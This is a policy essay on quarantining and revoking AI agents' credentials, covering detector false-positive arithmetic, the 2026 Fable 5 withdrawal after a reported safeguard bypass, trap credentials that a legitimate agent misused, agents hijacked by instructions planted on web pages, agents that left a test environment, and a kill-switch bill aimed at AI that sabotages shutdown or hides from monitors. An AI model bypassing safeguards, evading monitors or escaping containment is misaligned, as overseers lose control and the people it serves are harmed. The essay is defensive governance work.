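Suppose a million agents are running and 0.1 per cent of them, or 1,000, are faulty. A detector catches 99 per cent of faulty agents and wrongly flags 1 per cent of sound ones. It therefore flags 990 faulty agents and 9,990 sound ones. If services refuse every flagged agent, only 9 per cent of the agents they refuse are faulty.

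The detector is fairly accurate, but sound agents outnumber faulty ones by 999 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces most of the alarms. If π is the share of agents that are faulty, s the share of faulty agents the detector catches and f the share of sound agents it wrongly flags, then

share of refusals that are right = π·s / (π·s + (1 − π)·f)

Responders can improve the result by lowering the false-positive rate, f, or by raising π, the share of checked agents that are faulty. Requiring a second signal can lower f, and checking only a group where faults are more common raises π. For example, if all 1,000 faulty agents run one scaffold version that 20,000 agents use, checking only those 20,000 makes π 5%.

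| Rule for refusing agents | Faulty agents refused | Sound agents refused | Refusals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Two independent detectors agree | 980 | 100 | 91% |
| Two detectors agree, but the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 980 | 4,995 | 16% |
| One detector, applied only to the suspect scaffold version | 990 | 190 | 84% |
| Every agent with the suspect scaffold version | 1,000 | 19,000 | 5% |

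Requiring a second signal before revoking a credential helps much less if both signals tend to be wrong about the same agents. Two detectors that both react to bursts of traffic will both flag legitimate shopping agents on the morning of a big sale. A complaint from a marketplace and an alert from the deployer's own logs are less likely to be wrong about the same agent.

Narrowing the search to one scaffold version works almost as well as adding a second signal, and takes no extra time once responders know which version is at fault. Refusing every agent on that version is the only rule in the table that catches all the faulty agents, but 19 out of 20 of those refusals are wrong.

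### When a wrong cut-off costs less than waiting

With one detector, services refuse about ten sound agents for each faulty one. These refusals are worthwhile if a faulty agent would have done more than about ten times as much harm as refusing a sound agent does.

Suppose a second, independent signal arrives ten minutes after the first. Responders can wait for it, or they can quarantine all 10,980 flagged agents now and release those that it clears. Quarantining them now prevents 165 agent-hours of misbehaviour but loses 1,665 agent-hours of work by sound agents, worth about $3,300 if an hour of a sound agent's work is worth $2. If the faulty agents each steal $500 an hour from bank accounts, they would take $82,500 in those ten minutes, so responders should act at once. Responders should wait if the faulty agents are posting spam that costs other people $5 an hour per agent, because the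 harm would be only $825.

The case for waiting is weaker if the fault spreads. If the number of faulty agents doubles every 30 minutes, 990 become about 1,250 during the ten-minute wait, and responders have to find each new one.

The same calculation is also a reason not to make the first cut-off permanent. After ten minutes, the second signal has cleared 9,890 of the 9,990 sound agents, and keeping those 9,890 out any longer prevents no harm.

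### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 an order aimed at some users of two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, ended access for all users. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. They were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was for the public and had classifiers, smaller AI systems that blocked dangerous requests about hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations that defend computer systems.

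Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June, on a call about something else. The officials sent him to the Treasury secretary. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

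A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned the company at 1 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic did not. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it received a written order at 5:21 p.m. to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving a foreigner in California access to a controlled technology counts as exporting it. The government threatened criminal and civil penalties in the letter. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it had cut off all users by about 10 p.m.

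Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the bypass mattered. Anthropic said the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws. It later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon's researchers had obtained working attack code for only one flaw, and that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security executive with whom Anthropic had shared Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. A source familiar with the government's thinking replied that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that the government would not have issued the order if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

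On the public evidence, Anthropic's argument is stronger. But the government never published its grounds, and officials may have had reasons beyond Amazon's report. According to Herrera and Nolan, the National Security Agency had wanted emergency controls even before Fable 5 came out.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations, more than 100 of them according to the South China Morning Post (2026) in *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for and deal with security problems, tell the government about malicious use and help write standards for later models, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). Restoring Fable 5 took more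 than 18 days, compared with less than five hours from the written order to the withdrawal of the models.

### What finer credentials would have allowed

A credential that recorded nationality would have let Anthropic keep serving Americans. If the credential had been anonymous, they could have proved that they were American without giving their names.

Agents would have made this harder. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that such an order can also cover a company's internal tools and autonomous agents if foreign staff use the model through them. Suppose an American firm has 200 employees, ten of them Canadian, and all 200 give work to the same agent. A credential that named only the firm would let the Canadians' requests through. To block only those requests, the agent would need a separate credential for each person,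 or a delegation chain leading back to whoever made the request.

Credentials that recorded organisations would have been more useful, because the government could have approved the 100 or so trusted defenders on the first evening instead of leaving them without the model for two weeks.

Neither attribute is relevant to the alleged fault, because a method of bypassing safeguards works equally well for an American. The dispute ended when Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, whoever uses it. Blocking the technique is more precise than blocking users by nationality, and it requires no credentials.

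Critics may also think that excluding users by nationality is worse than the shutdown. MacKenzie, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, noted that the order covered citizens of allies such as Britain and Canada. Because Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, American customers also lost access and had a reason to object. If only foreigners had lost access, fewer voters would have noticed and the ban might have lasted longer.

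An earlier episode gives this worry some support. Some weeks before the June order, the government asked Anthropic to end a foreign telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and a source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic quickly complied. Press reports named the company as SK Telecom, which denied any link with China. The exclusion applied only to that company, and outsiders learned of it only through leaks.

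Users already suspect that identity checks serve this purpose. Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5* reports that when Anthropic introduced such checks in June, an engineer there had to say publicly that they were unrelated to the Fable and Mythos rollout.

Agent credentials should therefore describe the software and omit its owner's nationality. Responders need the model and scaffold version to contain a technical fault, but they never need the owner's nationality. The drawback is that, without it, a future order like the one in June would again shut out everybody.

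### DigiCert's missing underscore

In July 2024 the certificate authority DigiCert found a mistake in some of its checks that customers controlled their domains. Customers can prove control by adding a random value to a domain's DNS records, and the rules require an underscore in front of that value. One of DigiCert's systems had left out the underscore. Under the rules, DigiCert had 24 hours to revoke every affected certificate.

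DigiCert identified 83,267 certificates belonging to 6,807 customers, according to its updates on Mozilla Bugzilla, the public site where certificate authorities report their mistakes. btw.media's *DigiCert's revocation deadline turned certificate validation into an uptime accountability test* explains that the system had not adequately stored whether the underscore was present, so the count was probably too high and many of the certificates may have been sound. An issuer of agent credentials would have the same problem if it had not recorded which scaffold version each agent ran. It could not tell faulty credentials from sound ones, so it would have to revoke them all.

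DigiCert told its customers at 22:36 UTC on 29 July that it would revoke the certificates within 24 hours, according to the company's own incident report (Rowley, 2024). One customer, the healthcare company Alegeus, went to court, and about 20 hours after the notice a judge temporarily prohibited DigiCert from revoking Alegeus's certificates. The order delayed the revocation by up to seven days (heise online, *DigiCert*). Less than an hour after the ruling, DigiCert decided to allow delays of up to 120 hours, with a final deadline of 3 August for every certificate (Rowley, 2024). The court order was not the only reason; DigiCert (2024) said at the time that some critical infrastructure operators could not replace their certificates in time without interrupting critical services.

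DigiCert at first planned to give extra time only to customers in exceptional circumstances. When customers learned of this, they began claiming exceptional circumstances in large numbers. The claims overwhelmed the staff, who stopped sorting through them on 1 August and delayed nearly every revocation. The company finished in five days instead of one.

A court deciding such a case may hear little about the people whom revocation protects. CA/Browser Forum's *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025), a set of slides for certificate authorities and browser makers, summarises the case for delay as being that millions of consumers would lose access to healthcare accounts, that the mistake was DigiCert's own, and that a week's delay would do little harm. The slides counter that the court did not see all the contract documents, and that somebody has to explain the public benefit of security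 controls. The judge's decision to allow a delay was understandable for a missing underscore, but the same week's delay would be ruinous for an agent fault that doubled every 30 minutes.

One commenter on the incident concluded that DigiCert should have revoked the certificates before telling its customers. That would have prevented the lawsuit but cut patients off from their accounts over a formality. The advice suits agents better, because services can lift a quarantine in seconds, whereas DigiCert's customers had to replace each revoked certificate, mostly by hand.

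The industry has since started to plan for mass revocations. Mozilla's guidance in *CA/Mass Revocation Events* required certificate authorities to have a plan ready by 1 September 2025, and a CA/Browser Forum (2025) ballot proposed that they also test it every year.

### CrowdStrike's 78 minutes

The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 was a security measure, meant to help the company's software recognise new attacks. CrowdStrike sent it to customers' machines without first trying it on a small group. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, but crashed machines could not always download the correction, and Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over the following days.

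A revocation order is a similar kind of update. If a responder types "above 2.3" instead of "below 2.3", every service refuses the agents that have installed the fix and admits the faulty ones. An issuer could catch many such errors by sending each order to 1 per cent of services and watching for five minutes before sending it to the rest. If the fault doubles every 30 minutes, it grows by about 12 per cent in those five minutes.

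A mistaken refusal is easier to undo than a crash if it leaves the agent's keys intact. In Ganesan's design, described earlier, the software guarding an agent's keys destroys them when it receives a revocation. That makes sense for a stolen agent, but after a false alarm every affected owner would have to enrol her agent again, so a quarantine should suspend the keys instead.

### A legitimate agent in a trap

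The gateway in *Optional Traps* revoked access for any agent that used a planted credential, on the assumption that a legitimate agent has no reason to use one. In one trial with six agents, the only legitimate one had the correct key in its instructions, but it found the planted credential on a debugging page, used that instead and lost access.

In another trial a legitimate agent saw the bait and left it alone, and there were far too few trials to estimate how often legitimate agents take it. The trials still weaken the assumption, behind many security alarms, that only an intruder does something odd. AI agents explore, and an agent trying hard to finish its task may pick up whatever looks useful.

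The traps also did not prevent any thefts that ordinary repairs would have missed. In a separate test of 60 sessions, attackers stole the protected records in all 20 sessions without a defence. They stole none in the 20 sessions where the researcher had removed the leaked key or in the 20 where he had replaced it with bait. The traps did identify and cut off the attacker in 19 of the 20 sessions with bait. The paper therefore recommends treating use of the bait as strong but inconclusive evidence and responding with a reversible measure. Its own gateway revoked access for 15 minutes.

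### Forged orders and false reports

An attacker who can imitate an issuer's stop order can shut down a competitor or disable the agents guarding a bank. To defend against this, the gateway in *Optional Traps* rejected orders that were unsigned, wrongly signed, more than 30 seconds old, or copies of orders it had already received. These checks take almost no time. In a test on Google's cloud, the gateway refused an attacker within 303 milliseconds of the login that exposed the attacker, including the time for the checks, while another client completed all 100 of its requests.

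False reports are harder to stop than forged revocation orders because the order that results is genuine. A marketplace that wants to remove a rival's shopping agents could claim that they are flooding it with requests. If agents sign their requests, the issuer can demand the signed requests as evidence. The marketplace cannot forge them, and the issuer can check a few signatures in less than a second.

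But the marketplace can plant instructions on its own pages that make the agents actually misbehave. The evidence is then authentic, and only an investigation of what the agents had read would show who caused the misbehavior. Population-level revocation gives the marketplace more to gain from this. If 500 hijacked agents lead responders to quarantine everything running the same scaffold, the rival loses all its customers' agents at once. Before widening an order, responders should check whether the complaints come from unrelated services and whether the agents had all visited the same site before misbehaving.

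Someone who reports a fault may also have a stake in the outcome without being dishonest. Amazon makes its own AI models and has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, which the June order hurt. Nothing published suggests bad faith, and Jassy reportedly told the Treasury secretary that he was worried about all the leading models. The government would still have done well to get a second opinion, and Moussouris needed less than two days to give hers.

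### Political exclusion

A government could use revocation to punish a company it dislikes. Anthropic had quarrelled with the Trump administration for months before the June order. After it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, the administration made it the first American business to be labelled a "supply chain risk". David Sacks, an administration adviser, had accused the company of being "woke". After the order, a person familiar with the matter told Axios that companies would now be afraid to cross the White House.

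The case for a political motive is circumstantial. OpenAI also delayed the public launch of GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request, which suggests officials were worried about powerful models in general. A week after the order, President Trump said he did not see Anthropic as a security threat and that it had "behaved very responsibly", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026). Outsiders cannot settle the question because the grounds for the order were secret, and that is a defect even if the officials acted in good faith.

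Agent credentials could make it easier to exclude a company for political reasons. In June the government needed Anthropic to switch the models off, and the company complied while objecting in public. With credentials, officials could pressure the issuer instead, and every service would refuse a company's agents without the company having any part in the decision. Having several issuers helps, because a company that one of them drops can apply to another, but a company whose agents really are dangerous can do the same.

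### The revocation authority as a target

Whoever steals the key that signs revocation orders can switch off every agent that depends on it. A false order that stops ten million agents for 15 minutes wastes 2.5 million agent-hours. The thief may also use the key to help commit another crime, for example by switching off the agents that monitor a bank just before robbing it.

Splitting the key among five officers, any three of whom can sign, protects against one theft. But reaching three of five takes 20 minutes on average, by the figures used earlier for escrow custodians, and an outbreak that doubles every half hour grows by almost 60 per cent in that time. A better rule would let one officer order a 15-minute quarantine but require three signatures to extend it. A thief with one stolen key could then cause at most 15 minutes of disruption, as long as the services also ignore a second order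 from the same officer until three have signed.

### What the safeguards cost in time

Most safeguards delay containment only if services have to wait for them. The times in the table combine the cases above with the escrow figures.

| Safeguard | Delay if services must wait for it | How to avoid the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated restriction | About 10 minutes before full refusal | Block the most dangerous actions at once |
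| Automatic expiry | None | Not needed |
| Notice to the owner | 24 hours in DigiCert's case | Send it with the refusal |
| Appeal | Days | Hear it while the quarantine is in force |
| Two-person approval | About 7 minutes more than one person | Let one person order a short quarantine |
| Public log | Seconds | Not needed |
| Exemption for critical services | Days, if staff judge each claim | Register exemptions before an incident |

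Graduated restriction means limiting what an agent can do before refusing it altogether. In *ServiceNow says AI agent kill switches need business context* (Anthony, 2026), Bhakti Pitre of the software company ServiceNow says that an agent that has stopped producing results may need only a pause, while one that is allowed to give 10 per cent discounts and starts giving 100 per cent needs to be cut off. ServiceNow sells tools for this, but the arithmetic supports the advice. On the first signal, services could block payments and deletions for all 10,980 flagged agents but still let them read pages. On the second, they would refuse about 1,080 agents completely. However, some harm looks like ordinary use, and the first step would not stop an agent from copying a database, because that only requires reading.

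Automatic expiry protects more sound agents than any other safeguard, because it restores them even if their owners never complain. The 9,990 wrongly flagged agents lose about 2,500 agent-hours if they are quarantined for 15 minutes, but 3.4 million if they are quarantined for two weeks, as long as some of Google's banned users waited. Expiry also readmits the faulty agents, so services need to renew the quarantine when new evidence arrives, as a later version of the gateway in *Optional Traps* did.

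Giving notice before a cut-off warns a hostile owner and gives others time to sue. Giving notice at the moment of refusal avoids both problems, and the notice can go to the agent itself in machine-readable form, with the reason and the expiry time. Email is not enough, because some DigiCert customers took its emailed warning for phishing and others said they never received it.

Appeals protect few people if too many arrive at once. If all 9,990 owners appealed and each case took ten minutes, 20 reviewers would need 83 hours, far longer than a short quarantine would last. An automatic retest should come first, so that people judge only the cases it cannot settle. The quarantine has to stay in force until the appeal is decided, because otherwise every attacker would appeal.

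A second approver mainly catches typing errors and rash decisions. Waiting for that approval adds seven minutes, in which a fault that doubles every half hour grows by about 18 per cent, so the second person should confirm the revocation after it takes effect. Two people who read the same misleading alert will probably agree, so the second should look at different evidence.

A public log of revocations lets outsiders see how often an authority revokes agents' credentials and whether its targets have something in common. Services could refuse any revocation order that lacks a receipt from the log, which would prevent secret revocations. An attacker could then keep faulty agents running by taking the log offline, so there should be several logs, any one of which can issue the receipt.

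Exemptions for critical services are the riskiest of these safeguards. Stopping a hospital's agents may do more harm than letting them run, but attackers will prefer to hijack agents that nobody is allowed to cut off. DigiCert's experience also suggests that many customers will claim to be critical once an emergency has begun. Hospitals and utilities should therefore register beforehand, and registered agents should run in a slower mode during an incident instead of being exempt. For example, a member of staff could approve each action.

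### Restoring access

Perez surveyed forty legal and policy instruments on AI and found that none fully explains when a stopped system may resume. He regards the staged return of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as a structured reopening, which such rules barely address.

That reopening started with the users whom the government trusted most. After a technical fault, it makes more sense to start with the agents that can do the least damage. An issuer could first readmit agents that have passed a retest, restoring their read access immediately and their permission to pay and delete an hour later. It should also stagger their return, because 10,000 agents reconnecting in the same second may look like another attack and set off the detector again.

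Restoring access may still leave users worse off than before. Fable 5 returned with a classifier that more often blocks harmless requests during routine programming. Anthropic accepted this to close a bypass that it said had exposed only capabilities weaker models already had.

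## Who may order a quarantine across platforms

A marketplace that blocks a faulty agent can readmit it at any time, but Anthropic could not bring Fable 5 back until the US government lifted its order. A quarantine across many platforms may need both voluntary blocks by platforms and binding government orders. It involves four powers: refusing an agent at one's own service, revoking its credential, ordering others to refuse it, and reviewing that order.

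### Who holds each power

| Power | Who holds it in 2026 | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing an agent at one's own service | Each service | Protects only that service |
| Revoking an agent's credential | The issuer, usually under a contract | Works only where services check credentials |
| Ordering others to refuse an agent | Courts, case by case | No AI law in force sets out such a power for agents |
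| Reviewing the order | Mostly courts, after the event | Somebody has to bring a case |

A service needs nobody's permission to block an agent, though it may have to defend the block in court. LinkedIn blocked hiQ, a company that collected data from LinkedIn members' profiles, and hiQ obtained a preliminary injunction against the block. The dispute lasted more than five years. According to Perez, LinkedIn won through its contract terms and a settlement, and no court recognised a general right to exclude. A quarantine that lasts an afternoon will probably never reach court, but a permanent ban might.

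An issuer's power to revoke normally comes from its contract with the agent's deployer or owner. The law can also require revocation. California's AI Transparency Act requires the provider of a generative AI system to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has removed the system's ability to label its output. A court can also delay a revocation, as happened to DigiCert.

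American courts have ordered action against botnets without knowing who ran them. Perez cites Microsoft's 2010 case over the Waledac botnet and the government's 2011 case over Coreflood, both of which named the defendants only as John Does. By the same reasoning, a court could order companies to refuse an agent with a particular identifier even if its owner was unknown.

Agencies have less power over third parties. The closest example is a 2026 Chinese rule on human-like chatbots, which requires app stores to refuse or remove offending apps. As a quarantine order would, the rule makes companies act against other developers' software, but it covers only human-like chatbots and app stores.

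### Missing authority and missing technology

A new power to order quarantines would help only if harmful systems keep running because no one has the authority to stop them. Perez tested this in the incident study mentioned earlier. He started with 1,480 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, and used 80 of them to develop his questions. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex then independently classified the remaining 1,400. He dropped 187 cases in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

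Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 cases, or about 80 per cent. Of the other 241, companies withdrew their own systems in 76, government agencies intervened in 58, courts in 41, and platforms or cloud providers in 34. An automatic cut-off inside the system worked in the remaining 32.

Perez then asked what could have stopped the 972 cases. In 340, somebody had the means but did not use them. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but either the legal authority or the technology was missing.

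| Type of system | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| Gives an output for people to act on | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 |
| Acts over several steps with little supervision | 5 | 30 |
| Total | 506 | 126 |

Overall, authority was missing four times as often as technology, but for agents, technology was missing more often. This matters for quarantines because a service cannot follow an order to refuse an agent it cannot recognise. Credentials would supply some of the missing technology.

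But the evidence on agents is thin. Perez counts self-driving cars and patrol robots as agents, and only six of the 30 agent cases in which technology was missing involved software agents. That is too few to show what usually goes wrong with software that shops or writes code.

The 80 per cent figure is also a poor estimate of how often people fail to stop AI systems in general. Perez counts a system as stopped only if somebody interrupted the harm. When a security robot ran into a child at a shopping mall, the mall took its robots out of service within days, but he classifies the case as having no stop. And the database covers only things that went wrong, so it may omit cases where a quick stop prevented any harm.

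The two models agreed in 80 per cent of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only 60 per cent on what could have stopped it. Perez also rechecked 24 cases where they agreed, mostly hard ones, and changed five.

The figure of 506 depends heavily on one of Perez's rules. He told the models to treat deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as a legal gap, because the law neither required its removal nor provided a remedy across borders. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases. If those 249 counted as technical gaps instead, the legal share would fall from 80 per cent to 41 per cent. Perez acknowledges this, and also that no technology can reliably screen out such content in advance.

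### Stop provisions in forty instruments

In a second study, Perez looked for stop provisions in forty instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI, including statutes, international principles, technical standards and company policies. Seven contain a binding stop provision: the EU AI Act, Vietnam's AI law, two Korean acts, two sets of Chinese measures and California's AI Transparency Act. Some of the enacted laws he counts are not yet in force.

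The choice of instruments slightly understates how much the law provides. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots that address much the same problem. Counting them as one would change the result from 7 in 40 to 7 in 28. Perez also leaves out measures against a single user, such as a Chinese rule that lets a provider suspend someone who uses its service unlawfully, though these are the closest match to quarantining one agent. The survey also excludes general laws, although an export-control order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5.

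The main provisions differ in who can act and what has to happen first.

| Provision | Who acts | Trigger | Power or duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, article 14 | The person overseeing a high-risk system | That person's judgement | Use a stop button that the provider must build in |
| EU AI Act, article 26 | The deployer of a high-risk system | Reason to think that normal use presents a risk | Suspend its own use and inform the provider or distributor and the authority |
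| EU AI Act, article 79 | A national authority | A finding that a system presents a risk and breaks the rules | Require a fix, withdrawal or recall within 15 working days at most |
| EU AI Act, article 93 | The European Commission | The Commission considers it necessary | Have a general-purpose model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |
| Korea's informatization act, article 60 | The head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body | Request an emergency shutdown, which the recipient must carry out unless it has good cause not to |
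| Vietnam's AI law, article 12 | Developers, providers and state agencies | A serious incident | Suspend or recall the system, or require this |

The relevant articles of the EU AI Act were not designed for fast incidents. Articles 14 and 26 cover only systems classed as high-risk, which probably excludes a shopping assistant. Article 14 requires a stop button, but no authority can press it. If one deployer suspends its use of a system, the system keeps running at every other deployer. Article 79 gives an operator up to three weeks to take corrective action. A company that ignores a request under article 93 risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

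The act does help with incidents that cross borders, because if one member state restricts a system that breaks the rules and the restriction proves justified, every other member state must restrict it too. Under a similar rule, a quarantine could take effect everywhere at once, with the first country's decision checked afterwards.

Under Korea's law, any central agency can demand that a company use an emergency shutdown, but companies do not have to build one because the science minister can only recommend it. The law does not name a lead agency.

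Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, is the clearest of the three. State agencies can require a temporary suspension when necessary, without waiting for the company to fail. But article 12 applies to the system and does not mention the independent services it uses. If the woman's shopping assistant went wrong in Hanoi, the authorities could require its provider to suspend it, but article 12 does not expressly empower them to make a marketplace refuse it.

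### The AI Kill Switch Act

The United States has no general law for stopping a running AI system. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) would create one for the largest companies. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026.

The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, that the company offers to others, and that earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year. The company would have to maintain the ability to take four measures: stop the model from producing output; end all users' access; suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use; and shut the system down.

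The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these after finding that one of four things had happened outside structured testing:

1. The system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
2. It did something its developer or operator did not intend, and this killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million of damage.
3. It hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
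4. It escaped control, meaning that it pursued a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

The secretary would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which would also write the detailed rules, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day.

The damage threshold is high for an agent incident. The 990 faulty agents in the earlier example, each stealing $500 an hour, would need more than eight days to take $100 million. But the loss-of-control trigger is very broad. Read literally, it covers a shopping assistant that keeps ordering unwanted bicycles, as long as the underlying model is large enough. The main protection against overuse is that the action must be proportionate to the incident.

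It is unclear whether the bill would have covered the July intrusion at Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the intrusion began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. But the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs. Roll Call reports that one of OpenAI's GPT models also took part. An exception for testing makes sense while the test stays contained, but Congress should state that the exception ends when an agent reaches somebody else's computer.

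The third measure is the most promising for a quarantine across platforms. An order to suspend a "use pattern" resembles revocation by predicate, because it can cover everyone whose agents behave in a certain way. But the order would apply only at the company that receives it. Credential issuers, marketplaces and payment companies would mostly fall outside the bill, so an agent that switched to a smaller company's model could continue. Perez adds that the secretary would have to wait until an incident had occurred, and that the bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for lifting it.

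Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends.

### Four ways to coordinate a quarantine

A government order has the clearest legal authority, and it can be fast. After the second Boeing 737 MAX crash, in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March, the European regulator on the 12th and the United States on the 13th. Perez notes that the American order grounded every aircraft of the type before anyone had established the cause.

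AI regulators are less able to act on early evidence, because most of it comes from the company whose system is under suspicion. The AI Kill Switch Act would give companies 15 days to report an incident. California requires a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but its law gives the recipient no power to stop the system. In the July intrusion, the victim had the best early evidence. An emergency authority should therefore accept reports directly from the services that agents are harming.

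Government orders are also hard to enforce abroad. Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order requiring Google to remove search results worldwide, while the European Union's highest court declined to require worldwide removal in a different case. A deployer, an issuer and a marketplace may be in three different countries, and an order against one may have no effect on the others.

An industry body could work across borders without a treaty. Browser makers and certificate authorities already use the CA/Browser Forum to agree on rules such as revocation deadlines. Browser makers can enforce these rules, as Google did against Entrust. The equivalent for agents would be a forum of issuers, model providers, cloud companies and payment companies. Its members could agree in advance, for example, that signed complaints from five unrelated services justify a 15-minute quarantine.

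Such a body would have weak legitimacy, because the people whose agents it shuts out would have no vote and its members may compete with the companies they exclude. Competitors who jointly shut out agents could also break competition law unless their rules were narrow and applied to everyone. Without a member as powerful as a browser maker, the body may be unable to enforce its decisions. Perez quotes a participant in the coalition against the Conficker worm, who said the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

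A third option is for the parties to agree on revocation by contract before anything goes wrong. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, or AULA. A registry would tie each agent to at least one identified person or organisation. Machine-readable legal terms would be cryptographically attached to the agent, and software would check them each time the agent acted. The terms could refer to legislation and court decisions, so that the check used the law in force at that moment. The paper describes revocation as a "legal kill switch" that extinguishes the agent's authority.

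Under such terms, the woman's shopping assistant could have its authority to buy suspended after three identical orders in an hour. The marketplace would then refuse the fourth order without waiting for an official to act. Because the parties would have agreed to this in advance, the suspension would be easier to defend than a sudden ban.

However, a contract binds only those who accept it. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework among its limits and leave practical testing for later. They propose that organisations admit only registered agents, which would help with ordinary commercial agents but not with one that poses as a human visitor. A registry tied to named people would also need the privacy protections described earlier, or every check could reveal an agent's owner.

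Companies can also warn one another and let each recipient decide how to respond. In the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies promised to share alerts about serious incidents. The signatories include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the call sets no deadlines, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

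Voluntary alerts raise the fewest legal difficulties because each company uses only its power to refuse agents at its own service. They are also useful immediately. An alert that identified OpenAI's agents on 13 July could have saved nearly six days. But not every company has signed, so an agent that loses access to Claude or GPT could switch to Gemini. The signatories' promise also has no deadline, which makes it a weak basis for containing a fault that doubles every half hour.

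| Model | Speed | Evidence | Legitimacy | Reach across borders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government order | Hours to days | Mostly from the company under suspicion | Strong, if a statute allows the order and a court can review it | Weak without cooperation |
| Industry body | Minutes under a preset rule, otherwise days | Shared by members | Weak for people who are not members | Strong |
| Contract agreed in advance | Seconds, if software applies it | Conditions in the contract | Strong between the parties | Wherever the parties operate |
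| Voluntary alerts | Minutes to send, then as long as each company takes to decide | Whatever the sender shares | Strong, because each company decides for itself | Only among participants |

These approaches work best together. Contracts and alerts can start a quarantine at participating services within minutes, and an industry body can set common rules for them. A government order is then needed only for companies that refuse to cooperate or have never joined. Such orders should go first to the few model, cloud and payment companies that many agents depend on.

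### Acting first and reviewing later

If a court must approve every quarantine order in advance, the outbreak keeps growing while officials prepare the application and find a judge. If the number of faulty agents doubles every 30 minutes, a two-hour delay multiplies it by 16. A quarantine is also reversible and does not reveal the owner's name, so it is better suited to immediate action than searching the owner's home or disclosing her identity.

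Perez proposes legislation that would let an agency order companies that provide computing, host models or carry agents' requests to interrupt a specified activity when this is necessary to avert serious and imminent harm. The order would have to give reasons, limit disruption to other users and state the conditions for resuming. It would expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary, and those affected could get a prompt review.

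Plans for loss-of-control incidents support immediate action only in some cases. Gruetzemacher describes two 2025 RAND reports that focus on preparation, one on readiness and coordination between organisations and the other on the institutions a response would need. He thinks governments and companies could introduce his circuit-breakers for accidental failures now, with little political difficulty. For an AI that deliberately resists control, he wants people to authorise each step and keep verifying the threat, with national-security-level authority.

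That division is sensible for shutting down data centres, but responders may not know in the first hour whether a fault is accidental. A short quarantine by credential is mild enough to use in either case. But Gruetzemacher warns that an incident starts again if containment ends while the threat remains, so somebody has to check the agents before the quarantine expires.

The best argument against letting an agency act before review is that the review may never catch up with it. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A federal judge blocked what he called a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government withdrew the order and issued another to the same effect. The judge held the government in contempt, but an appeals court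 reversed him because his injunction covered only the first order. Meanwhile, rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

An agency could keep agents quarantined indefinitely without a judge's approval by issuing a new 24-hour order every morning. The law should therefore treat any new order against substantially the same agents as an extension that requires a judge's approval.

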